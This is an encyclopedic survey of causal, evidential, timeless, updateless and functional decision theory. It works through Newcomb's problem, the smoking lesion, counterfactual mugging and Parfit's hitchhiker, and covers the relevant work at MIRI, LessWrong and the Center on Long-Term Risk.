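# Functional decision theory in academic philosophy and at the Center on Long-Term Risk

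## Causal and evidential decision theory, and the organisations involved

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated two main accounts, causal decision theory (CDT), which evaluates an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which evaluates it by what it indicates. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later rival to both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. It grew out of two earlier proposals from the internet forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, has published its own ideas about cooperation and threats, one of which starts from the same puzzles as FDT.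 Academic philosophers had published those puzzles decades earlier.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists break a choice down into acts, states of the world, and the outcome that each act would have in each state. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a state, on a scale from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. In an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone finds a mushroom and is 80% confident that it is an edible paddy straw and 20% confident that it is a deadly death cap. A good meal has utility 1, death −100, and going hungry −1. The expected utility of eating is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by credence: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving the mushroom alone has an expected utility of −1, so the finder should leave it. The general rule is to choose an act with the highest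 expected utility.

One act *dominates* another if it has a better outcome in every state. Choosing the dominant act without calculating the sum can be a mistake if the probabilities of the states depend on the act. A student might reason that whether she passes or fails her exam, she will have more fun if she doesn't study. This overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. In Schwarz's version, she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her without fun and 5 with fun; failing is worth −8 without fun and −2 with fun. If the probabilities vary with the act, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

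EDT and CDT agree about the student. They disagree about what it means, in general, for a probability to vary with the act. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. Writing Cr(S | A) for the credence in state S on the assumption that the agent does A, and U for utility, the formula is:

EU(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

The formula multiplies the probability of each state, given that one performs the act, by the utility of performing the act in that state, and adds up the results. Richard Jeffrey gave the classic exposition in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The formula doesn't mention causes, which its defenders consider a merit because the notion of causation is disputed.

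CDT puts a different quantity in the same place, the credence that S *would* obtain if the agent *were* to do A. With a double stroke for this second kind of supposition:

EU(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ ∥ A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

An example from Schwarz shows how the two kinds of supposition differ. If Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because he never did. But if Germany had managed to build them, the natural conclusion is that Hitler would have used them. The first supposition is evidence to fit in with everything else one knows, while the second requires changing one event and working out what would have followed.

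Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal reading in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Lewis later offered a formula that needs no special kind of supposition. Let each K be a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend, causally, on what the agent does now. Then:

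EU(A) = Σⱼ Cr(Kⱼ) · U(A & Kⱼ)

The credences here do not vary with the act, because the hypotheses already include the causal information. In ordinary cases, the versions of CDT agree.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle in which the two theories recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

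| Forecast | Payoff from one-boxing | Payoff from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (opaque box full) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing (opaque box empty) | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whichever way the agent chooses, and utility is proportional to money. On EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT favours one-boxing.

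CDT's recommendation does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is already in the opaque box. The agent's choice cannot change the contents, so q is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is.

This conflict arises even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is 1,000,000p, where p is the predictor's accuracy, and the expected value of two-boxing is 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. Lewis (1979) derived the general threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. If r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, the theories conflict once the average estimated accuracy exceeds (1 + r)/2.

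The argument for one-boxing is that the agent's only aim is money, and nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, and Caspar Hare with Brian Hedden are among its defenders. Two-boxers answer that the comparison is unfair. Schwarz remarks that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket will not make anyone rich. The successful one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Two-boxers can also appeal to an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both, and it seems perverse to reject the advice one knows a better-informed friend would give.

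Brian Skyrms pointed out a further oddity of EDT in 1982. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An agent who can see the contents will take both boxes, even if they follow EDT, because the choice no longer gives any evidence about whether the box contains the million. But an agent who is going to take both boxes should expect to find the opaque one empty. Refusing to pay is therefore worth about $11,000, while paying and then taking one box is worth about $890,000, so EDT recommends paying to avoid seeing the contents. Lewis (1988) called this sort of conduct "an irrational policy of managing the news" in *Causal decision theory*, an essay first published in 1981. He also granted that many philosophers who understood the issues well disagreed with him.

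### The smoking lesion and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's problem is far-fetched, so both sides have looked for more ordinary cases. The one that critics of EDT use most often is the smoking lesion. In this story, a brain lesion (or, in some versions, a gene) causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking does them no harm. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking should give it up.

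In the gene version, Schwarz assigns utility 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither smoking nor cancer, −9 to smoking with cancer, and −10 to cancer without smoking. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. Under EDT, the expected utility of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so EDT recommends abstaining. This seems wrong to many philosophers, because the agent either has the gene or does not, and abstaining does not change the risk of cancer. It only deprives the agent of a pleasure and a piece of bad news. Under CDT, the expected utility of smoking is one unit higher than that of abstaining, whatever the agent's credence in cancer.

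The smoking case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The forum post *Counterfactuals* shows that in both, a small gain (the cigarette, the $1,000) goes with a big loss (cancer, the missing million). Someone who would smoke but take only one box therefore needs to explain why they treat the two cases differently.

Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire and treat it as evidence of the gene. Smoking then provides no further evidence, so the agent's credence in cancer is the same whether or not they smoke, and EDT recommends smoking after all. The reply works well when the agent can feel the common cause's influence, but it helps less when the cause affects the choice in a way that introspection misses.

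CDT also has an embarrassing case, the prisoner's dilemma between twins. The police question two partners in crime separately. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Each cares only about their own sentence. Confessing dominates, since it saves three years if the partner confesses and one year if the partner stays silent. In the twin version, the two are psychological twins who think alike and know it. CDT still recommends confessing, because neither can influence the other. Twins who follow CDT will therefore both confess, each fully expecting the other to do the same, and serve five years each, whereas twins who both stay silent serve only one.

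EDT recommends silence here, even if the prisoners are not perfectly similar. If each prisoner is 80% confident that the other will choose alike, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 years for staying silent. Silence has the shorter expected sentence whenever that confidence is above two thirds. Critics of CDT argue that a theory of rational choice is flawed if it predictably leaves its followers worse off against opponents exactly like themselves. Its defenders reply that silence in this case is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, auspicious without being efficacious, meaning that it is a good sign about the partner but does not help the prisoner get a shorter sentence.

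Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. If each prisoner gets a million dollars only when the other declines a thousand, the other's choice takes the place of the prediction. He added that the best way to predict someone would be to make a replica, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, and a fellow prisoner is a readily available but imperfect one. Lewis held that one should confess however closely the prisoners resemble each other, and should also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But his paper described, thirty years before LessWrong opened, the situation that FDT takes as its model, in which an agent's payoff depends on what a copy of the agent does.

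Anyone who would smoke in the smoking lesion case and stay silent in the twin prisoner's dilemma disagrees with CDT about the twins and, unless the tickle defence succeeds, with EDT about smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a theory that gets both cases right and also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. CDT has a separate problem with choices that become better or worse by its own standard as the agent becomes more inclined to make them.

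### How philosophers divide

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,071 who answered that question, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.19% one box, while 30.81% gave some other answer. The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option. The other 714, two fifths of the sample, skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it.

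Specialists are far less evenly split. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the sample favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The group is small, and the figures don't show whether studying decision theory persuades people to two-box or whether two-boxers are likelier to study it. Philosophers at large were open to one-boxing, but the people most likely to referee a paper on a new one-boxing theory mostly thought one-boxing was a mistake.

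### MIRI, LessWrong and the Center on Long-Term Risk

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It originally aimed to speed up the development of AI smarter than humans. Within about three years Yudkowsky came to think that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem, later called "alignment". It took its present name in 2013, and until 2018 concentrated on mathematical questions that its researchers thought fundamental to alignment. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes its mission in that period as developing "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems". MIRI became interested in decision theory because a theory of how an ideal agent chooses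 fits that mission, not because it wanted to settle a dispute among philosophers. Philanthropic funders supported the institute, above all Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $14.7 million by July 2022. MIRI has since concluded that its research will not succeed in time, and now campaigns for a halt to AI development.

LessWrong is a forum and community blog "devoted to refining the art of human rationality". It began in 2009 with Yudkowsky's posts from *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog he had written with Robin Hanson since 2006. According to the site's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had grown frustrated with how people reasoned about AI and set out to teach the habits of thought he believed safety research required. He wrote about decision theory from the start. The site was busiest between 2011 and 2013. Contributors could publish arguments and get replies without going through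 a journal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, which Tomasik, a former software engineer who writes on ethics and animal welfare, helped to start. It aimed to find the best ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. In *Our Mission*, the institute's former statement of aims, Gloor gave priority to "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and identified smarter-than-human AI as the technology most likely to matter. Announcing its new name in March 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old one "confusing and grandiose" for a small group. The word "institute" also suggested a focus on academic publication, but the staff made grants, ran workshops and worked partly in fields where academic papers are less common.

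Two ideas from the Center recur alongside the MIRI theories. The first, evidential cooperation in large worlds, is the proposal to compromise with the values of distant, similar reasoners because one's own choice is evidence about theirs. It applies the reasoning of the twin prisoner's dilemma on a cosmic scale, and is no longer among the Center's research priorities, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on the subject. The second is the surrogate goal, a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that anyone making threats will target it instead of what the agent's owner cares about. Surrogate goals belong to the study of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how delegates bargain that leave none of the parties they represent worse off. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists this study as one of the Center's two current lines of research.

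## Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory all start from cases in which the same decision procedure may run in more than one place. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players use the same procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have made the forecast by running a model of the agent. Someone who follows one of these theories compares options by supposing that their decision procedure gives a different answer everywhere it runs, while someone who follows CDT or EDT supposes only a different act. Updateless and functional decision theory also change how an agent uses observations, which leads to their most disputed advice.

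Yudkowsky's timeless theory was the first to have a name, but for some time LessWrong's readers had only hints of its content. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) saw "little hope" that it would appear soon and put together an alternative from ideas under discussion on the forum. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published the post on 13 August 2009. Yudkowsky responded with a summary of the timeless theory six days later and a long paper in 2010. The paper on functional decision theory followed in 2017.

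### Updateless decision theory

Five months before Dai's post, Nesov (2009) posed a puzzle to the forum in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, LessWrong's usual name for an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, the agent had no warning of the arrangement, and Omega will never return.

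Paying now gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents who follow CDT or EDT would agree to the deal beforehand but refuse to pay when the time came. An AI that expected to change its mind in this way would have a reason to rewrite itself first, which the entry calls inherently risky.

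Dai had wider concerns than this puzzle. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai gives anthropic reasoning as the original motive. Anthropic reasoning concerns which of several possible observers one is, for example when many copies of oneself may exist. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) also includes the question of how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist.

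Dai's post puts the reader in the position of an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on that input instead of Z. Any program that calls S with X would receive Y. So would any program that calls a different algorithm logically equivalent to S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, with S embedded in it, perhaps in several places. Since the agent is unsure which program the universe is, it considers a list of candidates and returns the Y that gives the highest value of:

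Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

Each E is a complete run of one candidate program, P_Y is the probability of those runs if S returns Y, and U is the utility of the runs taken together. The agent never eliminates a program for being inconsistent with its observations. S uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing.

Counterfactual mugging can be written as a program of a few lines. If the coin falls against the agent, the program calls S and deducts $100 if S pays. Otherwise, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would have done and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S pays. Because the output of S affects both halves of the program, S takes both into account and pays, even though its input shows which half it is in.

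The agent still takes evidence into account. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and an AI must state the probability of red before each draw, with a score that rewards accuracy. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so a Bayesian would answer 4/9. Dai's algorithm gives the same answer, because 4/9 is the output for the input "red" that earns the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn. Updating and not updating lead to different choices only if an agent's response to one observation affects what happens in a case where it observes something else.

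Dai soon revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy and not just an output for the input at hand. The need for this is easiest to see with two copies of an agent in separate rooms, one of which sees the number 1 and the other the number 2. They win a prize only if they press different buttons. Considering its own number alone, neither copy has a reason to prefer left to right. But if both work out the best policy for the pair, and break ties in the same way, they can settle on "left for 1, right for 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as:

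EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a policy and M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the algorithm implements f. The agent finds the best policy before looking at any input, then returns the output that policy assigns to its input.

Dai left two large gaps. The algorithm needs a way to estimate the consequences of its own outputs, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but did not specify. It also needs a faithful translation of preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

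### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still smokes in the smoking lesion case. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summarized the theory as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent treats its choice as also determining the output of every other copy and simulation of that computation.

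The technical starting point is the causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed such graphs into a method for working out what would happen if one variable were different. Yudkowsky argued that they are incomplete. Suppose two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to compute 123 × 456, and an observer knows the exact physical state of each but has not worked out the answer. An observer who sees 56,088 on Mars will conclude that Venus shows 56,088 too, before any signal could travel between them. On the standard reading of the graph, however, one display should give no information about the other once the observer knows everything that went into both calculators. Yudkowsky proposed adding a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with arrows to both displays.

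An agent can add a node for its own decision in the same way. In the notation of the previous section, the rule is:

EU(A) = Σ P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe) · U(O)

The box-arrow stands for "if it were the case that … then it would be the case that …", and O ranges over outcomes. To evaluate an option A, the agent sets the node for its own computation to A and follows the graph's arrows forward. In Newcomb's problem, they lead to both the agent's action and the prediction. In the smoking lesion case, they don't lead to the lesion, so the agent smokes.

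In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) also argues that the two cases differ even by CDT's standards. A CDT agent who could make an unbreakable resolution before the prediction would resolve to take one box, since the resolution would cause the predictor to fill that box. The same agent would see no point in resolving to avoid a harmless habit that is merely correlated with a disease. This was Yudkowsky's answer to Nozick, who in 1969 had asked one-boxers to name a difference between the two kinds of case.

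A companion puzzle, Newcomb's Soda, turns the argument against EDT. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then choose an ice cream. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of those who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. After drinking, followers of EDT value chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so they eat chocolate. Before drinking, they would rather commit to vanilla, because it is then worth $501,000 and chocolate is worth $500,000. Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was too small a group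 to show what people in general would do, but the answers show that taking one box and eating vanilla can appeal to people with no theory to defend.

Yudkowsky also argued that CDT and EDT agents able to modify themselves would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. A commenter under the 2009 summary described a problem outside this class, in which someone submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against a timeless program. The timeless program assigns equal probability to facing a program of its own kind and one that follows CDT. Each program gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. The timeless program cooperates because its expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A submitted CDT program therefore gets 6, while a submitted timeless program gets 5. Yudkowsky replied that the theory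 was for problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides. In this problem, the payoff also depends on how one program's decision depends on the other's.

People outside LessWrong were also looking for such a theory. In 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported that Joshua Von Korff had a decision procedure that would lead an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

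### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares presented the idea to professional philosophers as a modification of CDT. When MIRI announced the paper, it explained that the name comes from viewing an agent as computing a fixed function from goals and observations to acts. The agent asks which output of that function would give the best outcome.

The central notion is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares define the behaviour of both as subjunctively dependent on that function. For example, two calculators in different countries that each work out 6288 + 1048 will both show 7336 if they work properly, even if their designs differ. If the function had a different value, both displays would be different. The relation does not require a causal link between the calculators or a shared origin,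 and it would hold even if aliens had built one of them. It also differs from correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If someone in Paris writes down what the calculator shows, what they write depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. An FDT agent therefore considers everything that a CDT agent would, along with anything else that depends on the output of its decision function. An accurate predictor's model of the agent is like the calculator in the other country, since its output depends on the agent's decision subjunctively but not causally. A lesion that causes cancer does not subjunctively depend on the agent's decision, because it does not compute that decision.

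The formulas show how close the theory is to CDT. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, x the agent's observations, and V the utility of the outcome. E stands for expected value, and "argmax" picks the act a for which it is highest. The operation do(…) is Pearl's: it sets a variable to a value, recalculates whatever lies downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest alone. Then:

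CDT chooses argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, do(Act = a))

FDT chooses argmaxₐ E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The quotation marks in the last line show that this is the agent's own variable for the output of its decision function, which the agent can reason about before knowing its value. Unlike the CDT agent, the FDT agent intervenes on the output of a function rather than on a physical act, and it does not condition on Obs = x. The observation affects only which variable the agent intervenes on, so an agent who had seen y would have intervened on "FDT(P, G, y)".

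In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, FDT gives the same figures as EDT and so recommends taking one box. A natural objection is that an FDT agent can foresee taking one box, will therefore be 99% sure that the box is full, and should then take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent expects a full box only because the function returns "one box". Imagining taking both means imagining that the function returns something else, in which case the box would probably be empty. The agent doesn't have to believe that the choice sends a signal into the past.

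The formula takes the graph G as given, but nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to draw it, because drawing it requires supposing that a function gives an output it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such an account the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

### Changing the output and ignoring the update

These theories depart from CDT in two ways that discussions often treat as one. The agent supposes that its decision procedure gives a different output, which determines what it imagines changing along with its choice. It is also updateless, which determines the probabilities it uses to judge the result. Supposing a different output is enough in the twin prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because the agent has not seen the twin's choice or the contents of the box. It is not enough in counterfactual mugging. An agent who accepts that the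 coin fell tails, and gives the heads branch a probability of zero, will see no benefit in paying, however closely Omega's prediction depends on the decision.

| Theory | What the agent supposes to be different | Which probabilities it uses |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act and its effects | Updated on what it has observed |
| EDT | The act and everything the act is evidence for | Updated on what it has observed |
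| TDT | The output of its computation | Updated on what it has observed |
| UDT | The output of its algorithm, or in the revised version its whole policy | Prior |
| FDT (2017 formula) | The output of its decision function for the observation it has made | Prior |

A theory can also be updateless without using causal graphs for computations. LessWrong's entry describes UDT as weighing the consequences of a policy more like EDT than CDT.

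The 2017 paper gives updatelessness less prominence than its formula might suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares mention it mainly when they explain how an FDT agent responds to observations. In two footnotes, they say they would prefer the agent to choose a policy, as in the revised UDT, but that the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems.

In a comment under the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the MIRI researcher Abram Demski wrote that "FDT was intended as an umbrella term for MIRI-style decision theories", and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. Demski considered UDT a more concrete illustration because it has a clear standard of success, which is the highest expected utility according to the agent's own prior. In single-player problems, an agent can meet that standard without a theory of logical supposition. An objection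 to the 2017 formula may therefore not apply to the theory that MIRI's researchers had in mind, and a defence of UDT may not answer objections to the formula.

MacAskill had objected that judging by the prior leads to absurd choices. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill argued that, judging by the prior, they should still pick avocado. Demski answered that the prior is used to rank policies, and that "eat whichever you turn out to like" ranks above "eat avocado whatever happens". This answer works for the sandwiches, as it does for Dai's urn, because what the person eats after one discovery has no effect on what would have happened after the other.

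### Three problems worked through

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns someone dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the hitchhiker promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the promise is sincere. Being left behind would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. The key decision is whether to pay once the hitchhiker is safely in the city.

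At that point, CDT recommends walking away, because paying loses $1,000 and walking away loses nothing. EDT agrees, because the hitchhiker already knows about the rescue and paying is no further evidence of it. Hitchhikers who follow either theory, and who know that they do, cannot sincerely promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert. If the driver is equally likely to misjudge payers and non-payers, non-payers have an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Payers have an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. UDT and FDT compare these expected losses even when the hitchhiker is already in the city, so they recommend paying.

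TDT's recommendation is harder to determine. Yudkowsky listed Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves but left the worked examples out of the summary. The claim is correct if changing the computation's output can change the driver's judgement, and therefore whether the hitchhiker has reached the city. If the hitchhiker first updates on being in the city, the rescue is fixed and TDT gives the same answer as CDT.

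The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Both boxes are transparent, and the agent sees that both are full. The predictor, again 99% accurate, put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

CDT and EDT both compare $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking one, so this time EDT recommends two boxes as well. The FDT agent evaluates the output of its function for the observation "full", without assuming that this is what it will observe. Suppose it would take both boxes if it saw the second one empty. If the output for "full" is one box, then:

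0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

If the output for "full" is two boxes, then:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000, and UDT agrees. Most of the $11,000 calculation concerns a situation in which the second box is empty, although the agent can see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They think the agent should reason that if the procedure for responding to a full box returned "two boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so that procedure would never have controlled the agent's body.

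Paying is harder to defend in counterfactual mugging. Hitchhikers who pay nearly always live, and agents who leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem nearly always go home with a million, so someone inclined to make either choice can point to what such people actually receive. In counterfactual mugging, half of the agents willing to pay lose $100 because of the coin toss, and anyone asked to pay knows they are in that half.

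Once the coin has landed tails, an agent following CDT or EDT compares −$100 with $0 and refuses to pay. UDT recommends paying because it still uses the expected value from before the toss, $4,950. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) suggests that agents should think of themselves as all their copies at once, in both the heads world and the tails world, so that learning which world they are in changes nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss the puzzle, but their formula gives the same result as UDT because it never conditions on the coin. Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability p, paying is worth $5,000p − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − p), so paying is better whenever p is above 50.5%.

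An older LessWrong wiki entry, *Counterfactual mugging*, describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined. Yudkowsky had argued for paying if the offer comes repeatedly, but CDT seems to recommend paying then too. In the 2009 summary, Yudkowsky conceded that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of the problems TDT left open.

| Problem, at the moment of choice | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
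| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the $1,000 | Keep the $1,000 | Pay, according to Yudkowsky | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Take both | Take both | Take one, if it pays the driver | Take one | Take one |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | No settled answer | Pay | Pay |

Whether FDT recommends the choice that looks worse at the time can depend on a predictor's error rate. In a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only after predicting that the victim will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing has an expected cost of $900, while paying costs $1,000. FDT then recommends refusing, even to a victim who has already received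 the blackmail letter and can see that the prediction was wrong. If the error rate is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons for accepting such advice. With enough notice, followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to take one box in the transparent problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as though one had. A follower of EDT would also pay for a blindfold, for much the same reason that the agent in Skyrms's example pays not to learn what the opaque box contains. But their main argument is that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. They concede that most people think it rational to take both boxes in the transparent problem. They suspect that those who would still pay the driver are responding to the story, in which refusing means betraying someone who saved one's life.

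The appeal to binding oneself has prompted a different reading of all these theories. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes leaving decision theory as it is and adding a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. The recommendations stay the same, but on this reading the hitchhiker in the city pays in order to cooperate with their past self in the desert.

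## Earlier philosophical theories of dispositions and plans

Starting in the 1980s, long before LessWrong opened, several academic philosophers argued that a choice can be rational because it comes from a good disposition or belongs to a good plan, even if another act would produce a better outcome at the time. Greene, in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), traces much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem to what people compare. If they compare acts while holding the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more, but if they compare ways of making decisions, starting before the prediction, one-boxers end up far richer.

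In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, these theories disagree with both CDT and EDT, which recommend taking the $1,000 as well as the visible million. Gibbard and Harper described a case of this kind in their paper on CDT, long before Drescher did.

### Gauthier and Parfit

David Gauthier hoped to derive morality from self-interest. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the main argument of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). It is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share that disposition, because it brings the highest utility one can get from dealing with them. Once someone has the disposition, acting on it is also rational, even though it limits how far they pursue their own advantage. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser.

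Gauthier's general test for a disposition is whether someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Greene restates the idea in terms of plans, so that an agent should now do what a plan says if following it would have maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Greene points out that Gauthier did not specify the earlier time. The best plan is to leave the $1,000 if plans are evaluated before the prediction, but to take both boxes if they are evaluated just after it.

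Parfit had already rejected the inference from a rational disposition to a rational act. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily very irrational, so the robber can no longer gain anything by threatening him. Parfit thought it rational to take the drug but held that what the man does under its influence is still irrational, and he called this "rational irrationality". By the same reasoning, it could be rational to become someone who leaves the $1,000 but still irrational to leave it. A two-boxer who agrees with Parfit can accept that one-boxers get rich because of their disposition without conceding that one-boxing is rational.

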